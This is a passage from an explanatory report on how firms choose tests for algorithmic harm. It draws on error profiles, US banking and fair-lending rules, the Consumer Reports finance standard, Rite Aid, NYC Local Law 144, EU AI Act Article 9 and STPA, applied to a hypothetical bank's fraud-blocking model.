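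Commercial interests also influence whose problems a team looks for. When Madaio and colleagues asked teams which groups they would put first in an evaluation, some participants began with the severity of the harm. But most teams had no direct contact with the people affected, so they had to guess at it. Teams also considered how easily they could get data or fix a problem, whether the problem might become a newspaper headline, and which markets mattered most to the business. One team mentioned speakers of British English, whose problems it could fix quickly, although the researchers thought these speakers were unlikely to receive especially poor service.

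The same study includes a team that built fraud detection for money-transfer companies. The fraud specialists wanted the strictest possible model, while the commercial side wanted a more flexible one that would not label almost every client a fraudster. One team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team's manager did not think it was their role to settle it, because "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customer was the transfer company. People whose payments might be wrongly flagged had no part in the discussion. The commercial side's wish for fewer flags probably served them better than the specialists' wish for more, but only because their interests happened to coincide with the company's, so they could lose that benefit if the company's costs changed.

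### Error profiles and divided interests

An outsider can sometimes tell from a system's errors that the firm may have counted its own losses first. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) base a legal argument on this idea in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf pursues their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies and public bodies that make decisions with algorithms as agents of the public. They propose looking for conflicts of interest in the system's error profile, which is how often it makes each kind of error and for which groups.

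If a system makes few errors of either kind for any group, Cofone and Strandburg see little reason for suspicion. If it makes many errors of both kinds, the decision-maker should have to justify using it at all. The cases in between are harder. Cofone and Strandburg reason that random errors would fall about equally in both directions, so a lopsided profile suggests that somebody either chose to favour one kind of error or never considered the balance.

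There may be a good reason for the imbalance. Criminal law lets some guilty people go free to protect the innocent. Refusing food assistance to a family that needs it is almost certainly worse than giving it to a family that doesn't. One kind of error may also be much easier to prevent than the other.

But an imbalance may also arise because only one kind of error hurts the decision-maker. A cautious lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it may turn away many people who would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg also discuss PredPol, a system that predicts where crimes will occur, and cite an analysis that put its false positives at 99.4% to 99.9%, depending on the type of crime. In their account, police departments complain when the system misses a crime but not when it wrongly predicts one, and the people it flags have no say.

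Differences in the kinds of error made for each group are a further warning sign, even when total error rates match. COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but its errors more often overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants.

Cofone and Strandburg treat such patterns as grounds for a rebuttable presumption. The decision-maker would have to explain the imbalance and disclose enough about the system for others to judge the explanation. They argue that publishing error rates would not reveal trade secrets or help anyone cheat the system. A firm that publishes only accuracy or F1 withholds the figures needed to make this argument, intentionally or not.

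When one outcome is as rare as fraud, measuring a model's error profile in numbers or in percentages can lead to opposite conclusions. Cofone and Strandburg allow for both. Model B wrongly blocks 5,000 genuine payments and misses 400 frauds, so by number its errors fall mainly on honest customers. But it blocks only 0.5% of genuine payments and misses 20% of frauds, so by rate it errs more towards missing fraud. Matching the two rates at 20% would be absurd, because the bank would then block 199,600 genuine payments a month.

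The outsider also needs to know who bears the harm from each kind of error. If the bank must refund stolen money but owes nothing for a wrong block, switching from Model A to Model B would save it 400 refunds a month, while customers would bear most of the harm from 4,000 more wrong blocks. If customers bear most fraud losses themselves, the bank gains less from catching fraud and may prefer Model A, which will bring fewer complaints. In both cases, either model might be better for customers. The outsider can use the error profile to ask the bank for its reasons, but needs evidence about harm to judge them. The profile also leaves out any harm that doesn't come from an error.

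### The case for familiar tests

Familiar tests make comparison easier, which is the advantage practitioners mention most. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about benchmarks. All three groups used them to compare models. One academic said that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing", and another interviewee said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Such incentives help to keep a test in use, but shared tests are also useful, because if every team invented its own measure of harm, nobody could tell whose product was safer.

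Familiar tests also make it easy to spot a regression, which is a change that makes a system worse. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees described how a falling score led engineers to look for the cause and discover that they had made a mistake. It helps to catch regressions quickly. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 29.6% of respondents had used automated evaluations that run on a schedule, and one team ran them every day. If the bank retrained Model A and its recall fell from 60% to 45%, the bank would know within hours that something was wrong, while interviews with customers might take weeks to reveal the same fault.

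Another strength is that statisticians know how these metrics behave. If a month's 2,000 frauds resemble a random sample of the frauds the bank faces, the 95% margin of error for Model A's recall is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 2,000), or about 2 percentage points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between the two models. Suppose the bank also interviewed 20 randomly chosen customers it had wrongly blocked, and five had missed a bill as a result. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The interviews address the more important question, but they cost so much that the bank can afford only a few.

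A fixed rule applied to the same recorded decisions also gives the same result every time. Newer methods can be less dependable. Many teams now use one language model to grade another's answers, and 65.6% of respondents to the Microsoft survey reported that such evaluations were unreliable. Nahar and colleagues found that some teams used a model as judge even where a mechanical check would have worked better, such as testing whether generated code follows the rules of its programming language.

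Hardy and colleagues' interviews suggest when it is sound to prefer familiar tests. A poor benchmark score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it released. In product and policy work, where decisions affect people directly, most interviewees wanted further evidence before relying on a model. One likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

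A familiar metric can be more useful when it closely matches the system's purpose. Speech recognition developers were satisfied with word error rate because a speech recogniser is supposed to get the words right. But an average can hide a gap like the one Shelby and colleagues reported between Black and white speakers, so the developers would still need to calculate the rate for each group.

The preference for familiar tests misleads when a team takes a good score as proof that the system is fit for use. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by its measured accuracy. The preference also misleads when a team compares systems that make different kinds of error. The bank can sensibly recalculate its four metrics after every change to Model A and stop any release that makes them worse. But it can't use them alone to choose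 between Model A and Model B, because none of them measures how much an error harms the customer.

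## How laws and standards steer the choice of tests

Laws and standards can change what a firm tests even when its own incentives favour familiar tests. A rule might specify whose losses count, set a metric that every firm must report, or require a firm to assess the risks before it tests. The effect on testing then depends largely on which decisions the rule leaves to the firm.

### Whose losses count

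Large banks in the United States manage errors in their models under guidance from their regulators. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed issued as SR 26-2. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". These include financial loss, errors in financial statements, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. The more complex and material a model is, the more rigorously the bank should test it. Materiality depends on the model's exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions, and on its purpose. Models that help a bank meet regulations or manage its own financial risk are generally more material.

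This approach affects which tests get priority. Suppose the bank also has a model that estimates losses on its whole loan portfolio. Under SR 26-2, that model would probably get more testing than one that screens small payments, even if a wrongly blocked payment could leave a customer without money for rent. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but in light of the model's objectives and business use. The bank could do this by checking whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, without checking how the blocks affected customers.

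Hand, in *Test AI, Against What?*, objects that every injury on the regulators' list "is an injury to the institution". Hand works for Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products and has published a rival standard. The objection slightly overstates the text, since the list is open-ended and the definition doesn't specify who must suffer the financial consequences. A bank could count a customer's £300 loss, but the guidance contains no instruction to do so, and the rules for materiality direct the bank's effort towards models that matter to its own business. Hand accepts that this is a coherent way to write guidance on the soundness of banks.

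SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve and its partners describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It would cover the bank's Models A and B, which are ordinary statistical models, but not a chatbot that explained to customers why the bank had blocked their payments. Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for such tools. Banks that don't follow SR 26-2 face no supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

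### A standard written for the customer

Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, published in 2026, focuses instead on whether a product is "actually working for the consumer". It has nine principles, each with criteria and procedures for checking them. The table gives a question the bank could ask under each principle.

| Principle | Question for the bank's payment system |
|---|---|
| Security and trust | Does it stop fraud before customers lose money? |
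| Privacy and data minimisation | Does the fraud score use more personal data than it needs? |
| Transparency and accountability | Can a blocked customer find out why, and who is responsible? |
| Honesty and non-manipulation | Is the reason given for a block the real one? |
| Reliability and operational integrity | Do similar payments get the same decision? |
| Consumer agency and control | Can the customer challenge a block? |
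| Duty of loyalty | Did the bank set the blocking threshold to suit its customers or itself? |
| Fairness and nondiscrimination | Does a customer's ethnicity affect the chance of a block? |
| Duty of vigor | Does the bank tell blocked customers about rights they might not know they have? |

Only some of these questions are about the model. To answer the others, the bank would have to test its messages and complaints process, and examine why it chose its threshold. Consumer Reports argues in an accompanying article, *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, that the duties of loyalty and vigor have no real equivalent in model risk management. A bank can fully validate a model and still use it to make money at its customers' expense.

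Consumer Reports based the criteria on its earlier tests of payment services, banking apps and investment platforms, a review of existing regulation, and discussions with academics, regulators and firms. No law requires a bank to adopt the criteria. Hand hopes that banks will run the procedures before launching a product and that regulators will cite them, while Consumer Reports tests products itself as an anonymous customer. Until a regulator or a large buyer insists on the standard, it will have little effect beyond helping willing firms decide what to test.

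### A fairness test with invented customers

Under the eighth principle, Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination* calls for tests with synthetic personas, which are invented customers who have the same relevant finances but differ in a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. The tester then checks whether any difference in the results is statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance.

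Suppose the bank invents 500 pairs of payments near the blocking threshold. Within each pair, the amount, recipient and account history are identical, but the customers' names suggest different ethnic groups. Model B gives both payments the same result in 440 pairs. In 50 pairs it blocks only the payment from the customer with the minority name, and in the other 10 only the payment from the customer with the majority name.

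If names made no difference, the 60 pairs with different results should split about evenly, like 60 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a million. With only 50 pairs, the same pattern might produce a split of 5 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The bank therefore needs enough pairs to detect a gap, and it still has to decide how large a gap matters.

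Because the tester invents the customers, the bank doesn't need to know the ethnicity of any real ones. This removes one of the obstacles that Madaio and colleagues found in product teams. The same method works for text. Consumer Reports also wants firms to check whether a product gives some groups more encouragement, or more warnings, than others.

However, the test can miss unequal outcomes caused by the factors it holds constant. Suppose Model B blocks 2% of one group's genuine payments and 0.4% of everyone else's because it treats transfers abroad as suspicious, and that group sends more of them. Both payments in each invented pair go to the same place, so the model treats them alike and the test finds no difference. The destination is a proxy, a neutral-looking factor that partly stands in for ethnicity. Consumer Reports asks for a separate test for proxies, and the bank could also compare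 blocking rates among its real customers. It would need both kinds of evidence to tell whether the model responds to ethnicity itself or to something correlated with it.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

US lending law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group without a legitimate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. For almost 50 years Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised both kinds of claim, so lenders had a legal reason to measure how their models affected different groups.

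The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The Fair Housing Act also forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of such a trait, and the Supreme Court has read that wording as covering effects. The CFPB found no comparable phrase in the credit law. It also worried that, to avoid claims, lenders might reject useful new policies or take protected traits into account.

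Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. If a model has learned to use a proxy, no one may have meant to discriminate, and an effects test might be the only way to detect the problem. The CFPB replied that policy arguments cannot override the law.

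The courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Many lenders still have legal reasons to test for unequal effects. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and various state laws. Some industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using statistical estimates of applicants' demographics to check for discrimination. States can also treat a failure to test as part of a violation. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, which alleged, among other things,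 that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

Consumer Reports argues that lenders should test whatever the law says about liability, because a lender that doesn't test "cannot know whether its system discriminates". This is a good argument for a lender that wants to avoid discriminating. Consumer Reports also says that a lender that doesn't test can't claim that it doesn't discriminate intentionally. This is less convincing, because failing to look for a harm is different from intending it.

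Consumer Reports also warns that a lender which finds a proxy and leaves it in place has documented knowledge that would strengthen a claim of intentional discrimination. This warning may discourage testing, because a cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to look. Under the old rule, avoiding the test gave a lender less protection, because a claimant could rely on the model's effects without proving what the lender knew. The change to Regulation B therefore removes a penalty for failing the test and also weakens the incentive to run it.

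### Rite Aid and the failure to test

Regulators can use consumer protection law against companies that fail to test their systems, without relying on discrimination law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case in December 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police. According to the FTC's complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

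According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track how often it produced false matches afterwards. It also let staff add poor-quality images to the database, which made false matches more likely. The FTC argued that these failures were unfair under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

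In the Rite Aid case, testing accuracy also tested for consumer harm, because a false match could lead directly to a search or an accusation. The useful measurement was the share of alerts that were wrong in Rite Aid's shops, with the cameras and images it used there. A good score from the supplier on clear photographs would have been weak evidence of that share.

The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also required safeguards, including testing, for other automated systems that use biometric data to flag customers as security risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and because it settled, no court decided whether failing to test was unfair.

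The FTC has since announced that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact or "unfair discrimination" claims, a change that Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates to August 2026. The FTC would now be less likely to rely on the Rite Aid complaint's allegation that false matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. But it says it will keep using section 5 to protect consumers, and a claim that Rite Aid failed to check for false matches would still fit that purpose. If the hypothetical bank blocked payments for years without checking how many were genuine, a regulator could make a similar argument without comparing groups.

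### A metric fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144 is much more specific about what to measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two.

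For a tool that selects candidates, the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%) to the next stage. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. That would fail the 80% rule used elsewhere in employment testing, but Local Law 144 specifies the metric without setting a pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

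When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, and compares those shares. This comparison can hide a large difference among the highest scores. If 25 of 50 men and 25 of 50 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

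The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses suitable people. A tool that picked candidates at random would usually score close to 1.0, however many good applicants it rejected. The required audit leaves out age and disability, although a screening tool could easily disadvantage older or disabled candidates. An employer that ran only this audit would test for one kind of allocative harm, and only among the groups named in the rules.

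Few employers have published even this one number. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider usually can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

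Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller reviewed the responsible city department's checks of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same group. The formula for the impact ratio was clear, but the city still had to identify which companies should be calculating it.

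### Risk assessment before testing

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management process throughout each system's life. They must identify and address known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

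As part of this process, Article 9 requires providers to test a system before they release it and use the results to find suitable ways of reducing the risks. They must also check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose, so providers have to choose both the metrics and the thresholds before they see the results.

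This timing matters at the bank, where only Model A meets the proposed limit of blocking no more than 0.3% of genuine payments. If the bank had set that limit in advance, it couldn't raise it to 1% after seeing Model B's result and then report that Model B had passed. But Article 9 doesn't specify which limit is right. If the bank had chosen 1% at the start, it would have followed the sequence and could approve either model, unless someone challenged the limit as unsuitable.

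The example is only an illustration, because the Act doesn't classify the bank's payment system as high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The bank would need to follow Article 9's testing requirements for a model that screens loan applicants but not for its payment model, even though the payment model could cut off a customer's money. Other laws on payments and data protection might still apply to the payment model.

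The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

### Fixed metrics and risk-based duties

A fixed metric makes results comparable and gives a regulator something definite to check. Two auditors with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio, and a regulator can order an employer to publish it without first settling what fairness means. But everyone then tests for the harm the lawmakers had in mind. The impact ratio would not help a candidate whom a tool rejected because it misread her CV.

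Risk-based duties can cover harms that nobody foresaw when the law was written. A lender following Article 9 might discover that its model rejects people with irregular incomes, and choose a test for that problem. A less careful lender could write a short list of risks, select metrics it already uses and set thresholds it knows it can meet. To challenge that lender, a regulator would need to understand the product well enough to name a risk the lender should have listed. This takes more expertise than checking a published ratio, and the lender will usually know more about its system than the regulator does.

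Common reporting requirements and tests based on each organisation's own risks work better together. A regulator could require every bank to publish a few figures in a standard form, such as the share of genuine payments blocked and how long customers wait for those payments to be released, while also requiring each bank to assess its own risks and add tests for them. The common figures would let outsiders compare banks and ask why one had much worse results. The added tests could cover harms specific to a bank's customers, provided the bank had to publish its list of risks and explain the thresholds it chose.

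## Turning possible harms into a list of tests

A bank that assesses its own risks has to turn each possible harm, such as customers missing their rent, into a test it can run. It starts by listing the people its system could harm and what each of them could lose. It then works out how the system could cause each loss and writes tests for those causes.

### Listing who could lose what

Cathy O'Neil, whose company ORCAA audits algorithms, told the US Senate in a statement that an audit starts with the question "For whom could this fail?" MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (2024) advises auditors to answer it for one use of a system at a time, beginning where the stakes are highest. If the hypothetical bank used its fraud scores to close accounts as well as to block payments, it would need a separate list for closures, because losing an account is worse for a customer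 than waiting for a payment.

Complaints are the easiest place to begin. They describe consequences that the fraud model's records leave out, such as the more expensive flight that one company director blamed on a delayed payment. Incident records cover problems that customers may not have recognised, such as a night when staff could not release any payments. The team can also use ombudsman decisions about other banks to identify failures that its own bank hasn't had yet.

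Many affected people never complain, so the team has to talk to them. One customer might say that she borrowed from a relative to cover her rent. Some people affected, such as her landlord or an employee waiting for wages from a blocked business account, may not be customers of the bank and are unlikely to appear in its complaints.

Experts can trace the consequences further. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses pollution as an example. Chemists know how a toxin moves through groundwater, clinicians know what it does to the body, and developmental psychologists know how exposed children learn. At the bank, a payments engineer knows how long a block can last, and a debt adviser knows what happens to tenants who pay late. A domestic abuse charity might point out that a block could strand someone who is leaving a violent partner, a risk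 an engineer might never have considered.

A team can also use general headings to list possible harms. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) suggests three: threats to safety, poor performance (including lost money and reputation), and sociotechnical harms such as the five types that Shelby and colleagues identified. For an automated insulin pump, the paper's list included injury or death, loss of comfort and autonomy, loss of efficiency and loss of money. The lead author prepared for that analysis by meeting two machine learning researchers monthly for eight months, but patients might well have added other harms to the list.

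### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a grid with stakeholders down the side and their concerns across the top. The bioethicist Ben Mepham devised the original framework, and ORCAA adapted it for algorithms. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, describes four steps. The team lists stakeholders inside and outside the organisation, asks them for concrete legal or ethical concerns, colours the cells to mark the main risks, and develops statistical tests and remedies for them.

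This matrix for the bank is only a sketch. A real one requires interviews with people from each group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

| Stakeholder | Losing money | Waiting for money | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers making genuine payments | Late fees or a lost tenancy | No money for food or travel | Blocks fall mostly on one ethnic group |
| Customers targeted by fraudsters | Stolen savings | Weeks without a refund | Staff doubt some victims more than others |
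| People expecting a payment | Unpaid rent or wages | Late rent or wages | No interviews yet |
| Call-centre staff | Smaller bonuses after long calls | Angry callers they can't help | No interviews yet |
| The bank | Refunds and compensation | Customers who leave | Legal claims |

The grid makes conflicts easy to see. For example, customers making genuine payments want fewer blocks, while a customer who has lost her savings would have wanted her payment blocked. The grid also shows where information is missing. Writing "No interviews yet" in an otherwise blank cell stops a later reader from assuming that the group has no concerns.

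*Algorithm Audits* uses Meta's settlement of a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements to show how a concern can become a test. The harm was that Meta's system showed the advertisements unequally by race and gender. The metric compared the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually saw it, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to shift to match the other. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the actual one, the distance would be 10 percentage points. The settlement set targets that tightened over time, with an independent monitor to check them.

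In that case, the harm was a property of the system's output, so choosing a metric was fairly straightforward. A cell such as "a lost tenancy" is harder to turn into a test, because the matrix doesn't show whether the cause would be the model, the call centre or something else.

### Assumptions that shorten the list

Two teams can fill in the same template very differently. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) argues that checklists and impact assessments often assume a shared understanding of harm and overlook the assumptions that practitioners bring from their own lives, their organisations and the media. The paper introduces a study of these assumptions but doesn't give its results, so it doesn't show how much the assumptions affect the lists that teams write.

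All three could happen at the bank. Engineers with savings might see a two-day block as a nuisance. The fraud department might leave delays off its list because another department handles complaints. If newspapers are reporting many scams, people may think of stolen savings before late rent.

Organisations may also shorten the list to what they can measure. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors measure in their place. An environmental assessment might measure pollutants in a river but not the illnesses they cause or the lost pleasure of swimming there. Metcalf and colleagues warn that algorithmic impacts could become metrics that suit the organisation but are "inappropriately distant from the harms experienced by people". The number of blocked payments would be such a metric for the bank, because a block that delays someone's coffee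 counts the same as one that loses them a tenancy.

A team can reduce these problems by listing harms before anyone discusses metrics, and by keeping a harm on the list even if nobody knows how to measure it. The *STPA Handbook* recommends recording any losses that the team has decided to exclude, so that outsiders can challenge those decisions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis and compare their results. For example, if call-centre staff list six harms from delay and the fraud engineers list none, the engineers have probably missed some.

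### STPA step 1: losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause the losses on such a list. Analysts work backwards from each loss to the actions that could lead to it, and then to the reasons for those actions, which need not involve anything breaking. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, a car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion set off the devices, and tow trucks had to remove the cars even though no part of them had failed. A payment blocker can similarly cause harm while working as designed, by blocking a legitimate payment that looks like theft.

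In STPA, a loss is anything of value that stakeholders find it unacceptable to lose. It need not involve physical injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to assess AI ethics, includes loss of fairness. The bank's team starts with three losses:

- A customer cannot pay her rent.
- A fraudster steals a customer's savings.
- Customers from one ethnic group get worse service than others.

None of these mentions a cause. If the team wrote "the model blocks a rent payment", it would be blaming the model before checking for other causes. The bank could add its own losses, such as the cost of refunds, but should label them separately from consumer harm.

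The team then identifies hazards, the states of the system that could lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Losses it could lead to |
|---|---|
| A genuine payment stays blocked for more than two hours | Unpaid rent |
| A fraudulent payment leaves the account | Stolen savings |
| A blocked customer has no working way to contest the block | Unpaid rent |
| The bank blocks one group's genuine payments more often than everyone else's | Worse service for that group; unpaid rent |

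A hazard must be something the bank can control and never wants to happen. A short hold may be a normal part of screening, so the first hazard needs a time limit. The two-hour limit is the bank's judgement, and it may be too long for someone standing at a till.

The wording matters because people will have to test for these states later. The handbook warns against vague terms such as "unsafe". In their guide to using STPA on machine learning, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analyse COMPAS, the system that predicts reoffending, and list "The judge misuses the system" as a hazard. This is also vague, because it doesn't specify what the judge does wrong. "The judge relies on a score calculated from another person's record" would be easier to check.

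The team reverses each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy. For example, the bank must release genuine payments within two hours. The handbook also recommends constraints for cases where prevention fails. If a genuine payment stays blocked for longer, the bank must give the customer another way to pay urgent bills.

### STPA step 2: the control structure

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can direct each part of the system and what information comes back. People and components with more authority go nearer the top. Down arrows show control actions, such as blocking a payment, and up arrows show feedback. The table gives the same information for the bank.

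| Who or what acts | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud staff | Set the score at which the software blocks a payment; release payments | Which blocks were wrong; which frauds got through; what customers have said |
| Model and blocking software | Allow or block a payment | Payment details; whether the customer has confirmed the payment |
| Call-centre staff | Explain a block; ask fraud staff to release a payment | Why the software blocked the payment; whether a release worked |
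| Customer | Send, confirm or cancel a payment | That the bank has blocked the payment; how to contest this |

A customer who phones to ask for her money is giving feedback, because she can't order the bank to release it. The handbook likewise treats a pilot's emergency declaration as feedback, because it can get a response from air traffic control but gives the pilot no authority over it. The handbook adds that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little, since a later step also covers problems with feedback.

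Drawing the structure can reveal a flaw immediately. At the bank, call-centre staff may learn that a customer's rent is due today, but they can't release her payment. The fraud staff, who can, may not know about the rent.

The diagram should show how people actually work. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed a system in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The warning is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling the doctors. If the bank forbids its staff to release any payment with a fraud score above 90, the model makes the final decision on those payments, even though a person carries it out.

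### STPA step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The team considers four possibilities for each action: giving it wrongly, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The table shows one example of each for the bank.

| Action | Given wrongly | Not given | Given too late | Kept too long |
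|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks a payment | Blocks a genuine rent payment on the day it is due | Lets a transfer to a fraudster through | Blocks the transfer after the money has gone | Keeps a genuine payment blocked after the customer has confirmed it |
| Fraud staff release a payment | Release a transfer to a fraudster | Leave a genuine payment blocked | Release the payment after the rent is due | Does not apply |
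| Call-centre staff explain how to contest a block | Give a number that nobody answers | Don't mention that the customer can contest it | Explain after the rent is due | Does not apply |

The context is essential, because the bank should sometimes block a payment. The context should describe the true situation, not what someone believes. "The software blocks a genuine payment" belongs in the table, but "the software blocks a payment that it mistakes for fraud" doesn't, because the mistake is a cause and the team looks for causes in the next step.

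Keeping a block on too long and releasing a payment too late are the same problem. An analyst would find the delay whether they treated a block as one continuous action or treated blocking and releasing as two commands. Listing the release separately also shows that a release can itself be wrong. If the bank pressed its staff to release payments faster without checking for wrong releases, it might reduce late rent but increase theft.

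This step can also expose gaps in the earlier lists. Suppose an analyst realises that call-centre staff might explain a block to someone pretending to be the customer. According to the handbook, an unsafe action that fits none of the listed hazards may mean that a hazard is missing. The bank therefore adds a fifth hazard (revealing a customer's account details to someone else) and a fourth loss (the customer's privacy). The team had also left a privacy column out of the ethical matrix.

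Analysts include an unsafe action even if the bank already has a safeguard against it. An all-night telephone line might help a customer who has been wrongly blocked, but it might be overloaded on the night she needs it.

### STPA step 4: causal scenarios

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. The software or staff might follow a bad rule, or hold a false belief because information is missing, late or wrong. The team also looks for cases where someone takes the right action but it has no effect. Five scenarios for the bank might be:

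- A customer confirms a genuine payment by phone. The call centre puts her confirmation in a queue that fraud staff check once a day, so they still think the payment is suspicious and leave it blocked.
- Fraud staff release a payment, but the software has no record of the customer's confirmation and blocks her next attempt.
- The alert that blocks a payment also locks the customer out of the bank's app, where the bank has sent the instructions for contesting the block.
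- A fraudster coaches a customer to confirm a transfer. Staff take her confirmation as proof that the payment is genuine, and release it.
- Fraud staff see only the overall share of genuine payments blocked. They don't notice that most wrong blocks involve transfers abroad, which one ethnic group sends more often than others.

The second scenario resembles the New Zealand case, in which a bank blocked a customer again on the day she had confirmed her transaction. In the third, as in an aviation example from the handbook, the event that creates the need for a remedy also disables it. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but when a battery did malfunction, the system lost power too.

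A scenario is more useful than a list of faults because it suggests what to test. "Message not received" could describe many problems, most of them harmless. In the full scenario, the customer can't open the app because of the same alert. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to make missing scenarios easier to notice.

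### From scenarios to tests

The handbook includes test cases among the possible products of STPA, but analysts often stop before writing any. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied the method to systems with machine learning. All 31 produced safety requirements, but only four produced test cases.

To turn a scenario into a test, the team chooses something it can observe and a criterion for an acceptable result. In their review of 791 ethical measures, Rismani and colleagues note that failing a criterion can signal that the system is in a hazardous state. The bank's team comes up with seven tests and adds the overall accuracy score the bank already calculates.

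| Test | Hazard | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of genuine payments that the software blocks | Genuine payment blocked for over two hours | Unpaid rent |
| Time from a wrongful block until the customer can pay | Genuine payment blocked for over two hours | Unpaid rent |
| Share of customers blocked again within a week of confirming a genuine payment | Genuine payment blocked for over two hours | Unpaid rent |
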